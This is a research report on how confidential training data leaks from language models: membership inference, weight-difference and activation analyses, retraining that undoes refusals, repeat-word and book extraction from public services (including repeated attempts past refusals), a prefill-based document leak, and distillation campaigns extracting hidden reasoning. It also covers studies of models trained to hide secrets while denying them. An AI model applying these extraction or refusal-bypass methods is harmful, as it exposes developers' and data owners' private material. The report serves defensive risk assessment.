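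An organisation can find many of the risky passages before fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues trained a program to predict memorisation from how the original model responds to each passage. Removing the 10% of code passages with the highest predicted risk cut memorisation from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

Leakage also depends on the fine-tuning method. One method that needs little compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, did this with Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects, then tried to tell those reports from unseen ones by comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assigned to each. The attack scored between 0.68 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Larger adapters leaked more, up to a plateau. Adapters also leaked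 more when they changed the parts of the attention mechanism that carry content between tokens than when they changed the parts that determine which tokens receive attention. An organisation can't easily use this difference to reduce leakage, because in earlier work the parts that leaked more also tended to contribute most to performance.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used their measure as a defence, penalising the model during training whenever it gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. In their tests, this removed most of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy, whereas reducing memorisation to the same level with differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the penalty, and the protected model learns from only half the data.

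### Molecules in a drug company's training data

*Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2024) examines a case much closer to confidential research. The group included researchers from the drug company AstraZeneca. Drug companies train networks to predict a molecule's properties, such as whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. If a company lets outsiders use such a network, a rival with a particular molecule in mind may be able to find out whether the company has been studying it.

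The main attack was LiRA. The attacker trains ten networks of the same design on similar molecules, including each molecule of interest in the training data of some networks but not others. The attacker records how confident each group's predictions are for that molecule, then submits it to the company's network and checks which group's scores the result resembles. The attacker needs the network's numerical score but not its weights, and only one query per molecule. A second attack, RMIA, compares the molecule with many randomly chosen ones.

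The researchers used public data as a stand-in for company secrets, with four training sets of 859, 3,264, 48,837 and 137,853 molecules. They set the threshold for classing a molecule as training data so strictly that no outside molecule in the test passed it, then counted how many training molecules did. For the smallest set, most versions of the network revealed 9 to 26 of the 859 molecules, compared with 2 expected by chance. In the example they describe in detail, LiRA identified 23, and the two attacks together identified 53. When ten false alarms were allowed, LiRA alone identified 100.

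Detection rates fell as the training sets grew, but for the two largest sets one of the attacks still beat chance on most versions. Networks that represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds leaked least throughout, and neither attack beat chance on them for the two largest sets. They were also among the most accurate, so a company could use them to reduce leakage with little loss of accuracy.

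The molecules most at risk were often the valuable ones. Only a few molecules in a large screening library bind to the target, and networks seem to memorize such rare cases better. For some versions of the networks trained on the two largest datasets, the detection rate for the rarer class was up to 20 times the overall rate.

The attack can confirm a suspicion that a particular molecule was in the training set, but it would be poorly suited to searching for unknown ones. The strict threshold for the smallest training set was just above the highest score among 859 molecules outside it, so a new outside molecule of the same kind would pass about once in 860 tries. A rival who tested a million candidates could expect more than a thousand false alarms and at most a few dozen real hits. A rival with only 20 suspects would be unlikely to get a false alarm, and would need so few queries that a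 cap would do little to stop the attack. A vetted customer who receives the scores could run the attack just as well as an anonymous user of a public service.

### Private chip designs

In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on public examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and on 703 unpublished circuit designs that their own laboratories had built up over years of research. They then tested the model by entering the instructions used in training, which contained each design's name, inputs and outputs, and a general description.

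The researchers used two programs to detect leakage beyond copied text. One compared the structure of the generated code with the original, and the other checked whether the two circuits behaved the same way, even if their code differed. Under the worst settings, 46.52% of the generated designs were similar to the private ones.

This figure overstates what the private data added. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions, and the researchers compared models trained with and without the private designs. Training on the private designs added an average of 5.43 percentage points, across 27 combinations of settings, to the chance that at least one of ten answers behaved largely like the original. The models trained only on public examples could already produce many working equivalents, because most of the private designs partly follow published ones. For a company, the smaller figure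 is probably a better guide to what an outsider would gain, although an average can hide the leak of one truly original circuit.

The researchers also tried to disguise the designs before training by making parts of each circuit depend on a secret key. This reduced leakage by up to 13.84% but made the model worse at writing useful code.

### From exact text to ideas

No software can prove that two descriptions of a research finding are equivalent, so most studies count matching words. Savine gives an example in which this method understated a leak. A training report linked a kidney problem in newborns to "maternal nimesulide use". One answer ended with "maternal use of nimesulide" and scored only 54%, although it revealed the whole finding.

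*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) is one of the few recent works to measure both exact copying and similarity in meaning. It distinguishes between reproducing the exact words, a paraphrase and the idea alone, and describes a method that discourages copying by adjusting a model's internal signals as it writes. In Pythia 2.8B, a weak adjustment reduced exact copying, but the share of answers that were close in meaning without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. A program rated the similarity between texts, and it can't distinguish a leaked idea from an ordinary resemblance. The result still gives developers reason not to treat a fall in exact copying as proof that the content is safe.

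The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model reveals. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that rephrasing the attacker's prompt cut the number of email addresses and Twitter handles recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original total. Rephrasing it in another language cut the number to about a tenth. Most laboratory tests supply the exact text that came before the secret, so they are closer to an attack by the well-informed insider described above than to one by a stranger, who would probably recover less. Recovering an idea that appears in many wordings may depend less on the exact prompt, but these experiments did not test that.

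Tests designed for personal data can miss a secret rule that a model has learned. In one experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, models had to give each applicant's portal number. A script had calculated the numbers from details in the applicants' files, using a rule that no file stated. When the rule was easy, models learned it and could often work out the numbers of applicants they had never seen. The memorisation scores stayed low, which is a good result for personal data because the models had not stored anyone's number, but the scores did not measure whether the models had learned the rule.

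If the rule itself had been the secret, however, anyone allowed to question the model could have worked it out by submitting invented files. The advantage measure would not detect this leak, because the model can learn the rule from either half of the data and the rule's effect cancels out. The penalty based on that measure would therefore leave the rule in place. A laboratory's most useful know-how often resembles such a rule, because it influences hundreds of documents and may not be written out in full in any of them.

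To measure that risk, researchers would have to spread an invented but plausible finding across many realistic reports, then fine-tune one model with those reports and another without them. People who didn't know the finding would question both models in their own words. Random numbers and identifiers can't replace such a finding, because they are unrelated to the model's other training data. A real result fits with published work, so it is easier both to learn and to guess.

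## Laboratory experiments: what possession of the weights adds

Researchers have already run an experiment similar to the one just described, though for another purpose. They invented facts, had a language model write thousands of documents about them, and fine-tuned other models on the documents. Then they compared how much an investigator could learn by only questioning those models and by also looking inside them. The investigator with inside access did far better, at least when the fine-tuning covered only the invented facts.

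Someone with a copy of the weights can use the model without the query limits and logs of a hosted service. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, the developer then cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The holder can also read the exact probability of every possible next token, inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain the model.

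Running and retraining the largest models takes costly hardware and skilled staff, so the *Framework* predicts that the risk from those models will come mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements give an AI company little protection, since the rivals it most wants to keep its methods from have those resources.

### Exact probabilities

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used exact probabilities to apply the calculation by Hayes and colleagues to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They calculated how likely a model given 50 tokens of a book was to continue with the next 50 word for word, and repeated this every ten characters. A short novel like *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

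To rule out luck, the researchers ran the test on books published after Meta had finished training its Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the pirated collection that supplied the test books, yet it had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter book, a program using beam search got the model to write out all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Beyond those opening words, the program supplied only the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped generating text.

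Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the internet, unlike a laboratory's design documents, so a model would probably retain much less of a document that appeared only once in its pretraining data. The gap between the average and the most extractable documents matters more here, because a developer could find that 0.6% of a random sample of its training data is extractable, publish the weights, and thereby release one document in full.

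How much text a holder of the weights can extract still depends heavily on how much of it they already know. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, prompts of 50 tokens exposed about 12.5% of the text in Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens exposed nearly 80%. For books that the model has memorised only in patches, Cooper and colleagues note that an attacker would need half the text as prompts, and might need 1,000 tries per passage with no way to tell which output was correct. An outsider looking for an unknown research report has no text from it to use as prompts.

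### The difference between two models

Many organisations fine-tune a base model whose weights are already public. Anyone who also obtains the fine-tuned weights can subtract the public weights from them to isolate the effect of the private data.

Write θ₀ for the base weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. For any document x, the gradient ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) is the direction in which a change to the weights would make the base model worse at predicting x most quickly. Training moves the weights the opposite way. The score

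s(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

is therefore high if training on x would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this idea to search public text for substitutes for a model's private training data. Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores produced many near-duplicates, so their program instead builds a set of documents whose combined effect would move the weights in the right direction. They then trained a model on the chosen documents and compared it with models trained on random public text and on the real data.

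| Task | Random public text | Text chosen using the weights | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judging film reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

*The first three tasks used GPT-2 Medium, the last Llama 3.2 3B.*

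The chosen texts served much of the same purpose as the private ones without closely resembling them. On a measure of distance in meaning, they scored 1.07 for the news task, compared with 1.11 for random text and about 0.69 for a sample of the real data. The program can only pick from the pool it receives, and public pools don't contain unpublished research. A rival might still learn which published work a laboratory's records most resemble. The program also does better if some of the records have leaked into the pool, which suggests that a rival could use it to identify genuine documents among doubtful ones.

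The same subtraction can reveal what the training data consisted of. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of the fine-tuning data belonged to each of several categories, such as news topics. The average error was 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT, a small older model, and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. Such estimates could show where a laboratory was putting its effort. But the method needs labelled examples from the same source as the private data, and an outsider would have to use public ones instead.

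An attacker can also compare the two models' answers instead of their weights. The test on drug side-effect reports in the previous section used this comparison to identify training records. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites another study in which comparison with a public base model scored about 0.77 at membership inference, where guessing would score 0.5. Anyone who holds both models can make this comparison, regardless of how the theoretical dispute over whether weights help with membership inference is resolved.

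### Recovering invented facts

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for traces of fine-tuning in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, for instance false rules for baking cakes. Most of the others gave bad advice on subjects like medicine or played a guessing game about a hidden word.

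The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens. They used an existing tool to turn this difference into words, and for a model fine-tuned on cake baking, the top results included "culinary". When they added an amplified copy of the difference to the activations while the model was writing, the text drifted towards the subject and format of the fine-tuning documents.

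GPT-5 acted as the investigator. With these results and up to five test prompts, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models and earned one of the two top grades for 30%. For the invented facts, those grades required specific details. With 50 prompts and no inside access, the two figures were 39% and 1%. With the inside results and no prompts, they were 82% and 24%.

Fine-tuning a private chat model and publishing only the result may not prevent this kind of comparison. In tests on ten of the models, the investigator did about equally well when it compared the final model with the base model from before chat training.

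Seven months later, a simpler method recovered the facts themselves from the same cake-baking and other invented-fact models. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, had the models generate text while scoring each possible next token by

(1 + β) × log p(fine-tuned) − β × log p(base)

where p is the probability that each model gives the token and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Tokens that fine-tuning made more likely rise to the top. The output contained exact drug names, vote counts and measurements, although the researchers gave the models no hint of the subject. On a five-point scale for exact details, the method averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models and beat the activation method on 19.

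The comparison mattered most for the largest model, which had 32 billion weights. Its average score fell from 3.49 to 1.82 without the base model, while the score for one of the smallest models fell only from 4.31 to 3.71.

The method also recovered material that nobody had meant to teach the models. The program that wrote the synthetic documents had reused a fictional expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, across unrelated subjects, and her name kept appearing in the output. A laboratory's reports probably repeat project code names and colleagues' names in much the same way, and an attacker who learns them can write more targeted prompts.

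Brzozowski and colleagues needed the full output probabilities of both models, but not the weights. Their method does not work on a hosted service that returns only text or only the 20 most likely tokens. If the weights are published, anyone can use the method.

### Diluted secrets

Each of these 20 models was trained on documents about a single subject, which makes its training content easier to infer than that of most real models. Minder and colleagues argue that the traces are a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. When they added one unrelated web document for every ten synthetic ones, the traces shrank considerably. With equal numbers, the investigator could no longer reliably name even the subject. Mixing in unrelated documents also made the models learn the invented facts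 less well, especially the smallest Llama model. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace, and fine-tuning for a general field such as medicine left traces of intermediate strength.

A laboratory's whole archive covers many projects, so a model trained on it would probably reveal less than the cake models did. A model trained on one compartment's documents is more like the experimental models, so its weights may be easier to interpret if someone steals them.

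Methods that used only text did best in a direct comparison. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. Some gave hints about a hidden word, some obeyed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and some tailored their advice to the user's gender, though no training document stated that gender. A small language model then tried to guess the secret with the help of various methods.

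The most successful methods had the model continue a text in which someone was already revealing the secret. They worked over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. In those two settings, methods that inspected the model's internal activity did better than guessing from its answers alone, but worse than the text-continuation methods. When the testers asked for the hidden word outright, every method mostly failed. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a request without activating the secret internally, so there is nothing for the methods to detect.

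An earlier draft of the paper reported better results for the internal methods, but the training data for its word and gender models contained no unrelated chat. The researchers later judged that this had made the internal methods unrealistically effective, so they repeated the work with ten unrelated examples for each relevant one.

The result is weaker evidence about hosted services than it appears. One of the best text methods has the model write the user's side of the conversation, which anyone with the weights can do but standard services don't allow. The models had also been trained to conceal information. A model that learned from ordinary research reports would not have that training, so a plain question may be enough to get the information out.

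Internal methods have since improved. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. On the diluted models from the secrecy experiment, the second model named the hidden word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method. It matched or beat the best text methods in two of the three settings. Training it took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. Dilution therefore makes a secret harder to read but does not reliably remove it, though a thief who gets one guess would still usually fail.

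### Retraining

A developer can train a model not to output what it has memorised. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether further training undoes this in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in two versions, one from before chat training and one from after. The earlier version reproduced long stretches of the test books, while the chat version reproduced almost nothing. After further training on novels by Haruki Murakami, the chat version reproduced most of what the earlier one had, including parts of two French novels, although the new training was entirely in English. The test books were not in the new training data, so their text must already have been in the weights. Further training might likewise undo the preference training that hid patients' names in the hospital experiment.

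The same researchers got similar results with hosted models by retraining GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their developers' fine-tuning services. But customers of these services have to give the training data to the developer, which can inspect it and refuse the job. Output filters also held back some of Gemini's text. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model without the developer's review and read its output without those filters.

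Retraining can bring back material that a model seems to have forgotten. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. An attacker who had only the later weights, and no genuine addresses, fine-tuned each model on its own guesses. Across six models, the share of target addresses recovered rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, it rose from 42% to 63%, while the same fine-tuning produced no increase in a matching model that had not been trained on the addresses.

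The effect was much weaker for random pairings and after training designed to remove the addresses. Email addresses are usually based on names, which gives a model a pattern to use. Research findings are probably more like email addresses than like random codes in this respect, but the experiment did not include any research findings.

### No recall

A developer can't take back published weights. It also can't make users install a corrected version, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. By mid-2026, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from one website, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A stolen copy is just as hard to recall, though fewer people have it.

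Permanence matters more for leakage than the download figures suggest, because extraction methods improve while the published weights stay the same. In October 2025, the best available method could usually identify the subject that the cake-baking models and similar models had been trained on. By May 2026, a method that ran in about 17 seconds on the smaller models could recover exact figures from most of them. A developer should run such tests on its own model before publishing, because it can't withdraw the weights afterward, but a clean result covers only the methods that exist at the time.

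Releasing the weights is also less risky if the secret will soon lose its value. If every competitor will have worked out a training trick by next year, the developer needs to protect it only until then, and extraction methods invented later do no harm. Findings that would help someone build a weapon stay dangerous for much longer, so the developer would have to be confident that the model could withstand extraction methods nobody has thought of yet.

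## Tests on public services: training text recovered from deployed models

Developers of public hosted services usually train their models to decline some requests, and they may also filter answers and can close accounts. Researchers have still recovered training text from such services, including an almost complete novel.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT. They first asked it to continue random scraps of text, and only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from the web. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, and after a few hundred repetitions it often drifted into other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it came word for word from the training data.

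OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the answers with nine terabytes of public text and counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included the full abstract of a *Nature* paper, fragments of code and people's contact details. In a sample of 15,000 answers, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

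The researchers found the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reports that ChatGPT then began to flag such requests as a breach of its terms. This blocked one way of extracting the training text but did not remove it from the model's weights.

Nasr and colleagues also took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and asked two models to complete them. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while a related model with less chat training completed 75%. Chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text from this standard test, so a developer could easily have missed the problem. Developers who want to know what a model has memorised should also test the version from before chat training.

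The attack gave its users little control over which text it recovered. Over 93% of the recovered passages appeared only once, which suggests that the model had memorized far more text than the attack recovered for $200. Someone seeking a particular document would have had to keep paying for more output, with no guarantee of finding it.

### Whole books in 2025

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover specific books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two that were not.

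In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. They went on to the second phase only if the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the part they had held back. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but repeated attempts sometimes got past the refusals. In the second phase, the researchers kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused, announced the end of the book or used up the budget.

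Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is strict. A program finds every run of words that the answer and the book share in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the whole book

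A model is very unlikely to produce a 100-word match by luck. The score can miss genuine copying, though, because text that comes out in the wrong order may not count. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Service | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
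| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The table is not a safety ranking of the services, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the best run. They also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude, but most runs across all books and services yielded 10% or less.

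Ten per cent of a novel is still a lot of text. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700, both longer than many internal memos.

A low score also doesn't show that the model doesn't contain the rest of a book. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but the researchers recovered more from the books they tested when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output described a pale shape moving between the trees and a named knight facing the attackers with his sword raised, much as in the novel. Ahmed and colleagues gave this only as an example and did not measure how often it happens, and the model could have learned the plot from summaries. With confidential research, however, a paraphrase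 would still reveal the finding, and a score based on exact wording would not detect it.

The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Ninety days later, in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and comparable public tests of 2026 models are hard to find. The results therefore establish that a large commercial service can leak training text at this scale, but they are a poor guide to how much today's services would leak.

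### From famous books to secret memos

Harry Potter is close to the easiest text to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised heavily. For one of the others, a 2012 novel called *The Duchess War*, extraction failed in the first phase on all four services, although the novel is in Books3, a pirated collection widely used for training. A memo that occurs only once in a training collection would probably be even harder to extract. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that duplication makes memorisation more likely.

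One occurrence can be enough, however. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that each came from a single document, although a passage can recur many times within one document, which weakens this evidence. A text also doesn't have to be widely quoted online. In their experiments with retrained models, Liu and colleagues searched two web collections of more than eight trillion tokens for the book passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, but 80 of the 81 test books were in pirated libraries. The models had probably learned from complete copies of the books. Nobody outside the companies knows how many copies there were or how many times the developers trained on each.

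The testers also knew how each book began. An outsider looking for a secret report wouldn't know its opening, but can still extract some memorized text without it. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. After generating several hundred billion tokens, they had recovered about 35% of the passages that the model was known to complete when given the true opening. The same search on a hosted service would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI then charged for the sister model of ChatGPT. A rival AI company could afford that, if the service let it send so many prompts.

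Someone who knows what a document is about may be able to recover its text without knowing its wording. Liu and colleagues prompted their retrained models with plot summaries and reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), who also worked on the ChatGPT and book studies, rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, pointing out that it counts any five-word match, when the usual standard is about 37 words. The summaries were also half as long as the original excerpts and kept their order, so they could have revealed some of the wording.

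Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests where the model had been retrained on a different author, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and for *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. A detailed description can therefore make a retrained model output long stretches of exact text. A former employee who remembers what a report said could write such a description, but a stranger could not.

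Ahmed and colleagues checked for training text by comparing the output with the books, and Nasr and colleagues compared it with text from the public web. The automatic search by Nasr and colleagues missed many matches: when they checked 494 answers by hand, they found 150 on the internet, against 70 in their own collection. An unpublished memo would match none of these sources and would count as invented, so neither study could measure how much private text the services produced.

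A model's plausible answer proves very little about its training text unless the answer can be compared with the original. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) repeated a published test in which a model "extracted" a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The test succeeded with Llama 2 13B, but it also succeeded with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2 had finished training.

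### An internal document in a public model

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered text from a document that Anthropic had not published. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 kept producing fragments of something called a "soul overview", and he drew out about 14,000 tokens of text on the model's values and character. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training.

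Weiss had no original to compare the response with, but generating it repeatedly provided a partial check. In the account quoted by Willison (2025), Weiss generated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis. A model that is making up a long text would normally vary it. Repetition would be much weaker evidence for a one-sentence finding, since a model can give the same short wrong answer ten times.

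Weiss used the public interface, in a mode that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Weiss thought the text more likely came from a later stage of training than from pretraining. A document meant to shape a model's whole character presumably had far more influence in training than a single experiment report would. Anthropic published a full version of the document, more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), so the leak probably did the company little harm.

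This case is a closer parallel than Harry Potter for an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own research. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that small collections and longer training both strengthen memorisation, and Nasr and colleagues extracted more from models trained for several passes over the same data. A model will probably never reproduce a memo word for word if the memo appeared once among trillions of tokens of pretraining data. It might well reproduce a design document that dozens of other files in a small archive repeat and quote, especially if anyone can use the model and a curious user notices an odd phrase.

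### Copying abilities through mass questioning

A rival can gain from a public model without extracting any training text, by training its own model on the public model's answers (distillation).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without any bad intent, so a limit on each account would have done little. Resellers ran networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it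 within 24 hours.

The requests were mostly about coding, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria so the grades could guide another model's training. Other prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, made in a post that also argues for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long dispute over what separates fraud from normal industry practice, since AI companies routinely distil their own models.

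OpenAI made a similar claim to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The agencies are hardly neutral about Chinese competitors, but it would be surprising if all these accounts were wrong about the basic practice.

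What a rival gets from distillation depends on the kind of secret. A technique that halves the cost of training leaves almost no trace in a model's answers about accounting software, so distillation won't reveal it, even if the rival copies abilities that the savings helped fund.

Know-how that affects a model's answers is more exposed. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on ten years of failed experiments, and the model learns to steer users away from them. A rival could send it 100,000 invented research plans and train a new model on the criticisms. The new model might learn to avoid the same mistakes without anyone at the rival reading the findings behind them. Someone extracting text has to pick the true secret out of many plausible guesses, but the rival could leave that to the training. The published accounts describe only the copying of general abilities, so nobody has shown that this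 works for research findings. But the experiment with hidden portal numbers, in which small models learned a rule that no file stated, makes it plausible.

The concern grows as models get better at AI research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers are copying each new generation of American models just as these models may start to speed up AI development.

Many recent models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that had been trying to extract this text since early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning rather than breaking into a database. OpenAI explains that this reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. If a model trained on confidential reports relied on one of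 them while reasoning but left it out of the reply, that reliance would show in the hidden text.

Developers have since made such copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI announced in November that attempts to extract reasoning had succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in its internal tests, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026). By the formula for repeated queries, a 0.2% chance per try gives an even chance of at least one success after about 350 independent tries. Members of the public can easily make that many, although a burst of failed attempts may get an account closed. The 0.2% figure is also an average over many kinds of attack, so it is a poor guide to the success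 rate of any one kind.

An attacker can avoid the developer's defences altogether by buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that this is much harder to prevent than direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop. The people who sell the conversations may have asked normal questions. Restricted use leaves far fewer conversations to buy and makes bulk copying conspicuous. To match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, 50 trusted operators would have to send 320,000 prompts each, though a large customer with automated agents working all day could conceivably send that many for legitimate reasons.

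## Case reports: leaks from restricted groups

Restricting access to a model makes bulk copying easy to notice only while the restriction holds. Since 2023, outsiders have obtained the weights of at least two models that developers had shared with limited groups. Outsiders were also reportedly able to send prompts to a third model, which was open only to selected companies. Other leaks and suspected leaks at AI companies did not involve a model and instead concerned secrets in office software, a meeting room or an engineer's files.

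### Leaked weights

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, CyberScoop reported. Approved researchers could fine-tune the model for any purpose. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to a torrent, which downloaders share by passing pieces of the files to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. One user asked Meta, through its research page on GitHub, to add the link there.

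Meta could discover this leak without monitoring because the link was public. Finding the source was harder, and Meta does not appear to have named the person whose copy leaked. In a June letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the release and how it was changing its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability". They noted that Meta had let approved researchers download LLaMA instead of keeping the model, its software and its data under central control. Meta vetted the researchers who received the model, but any one of them could make it public. As with an open-weight release, Meta could not then take the weights back.

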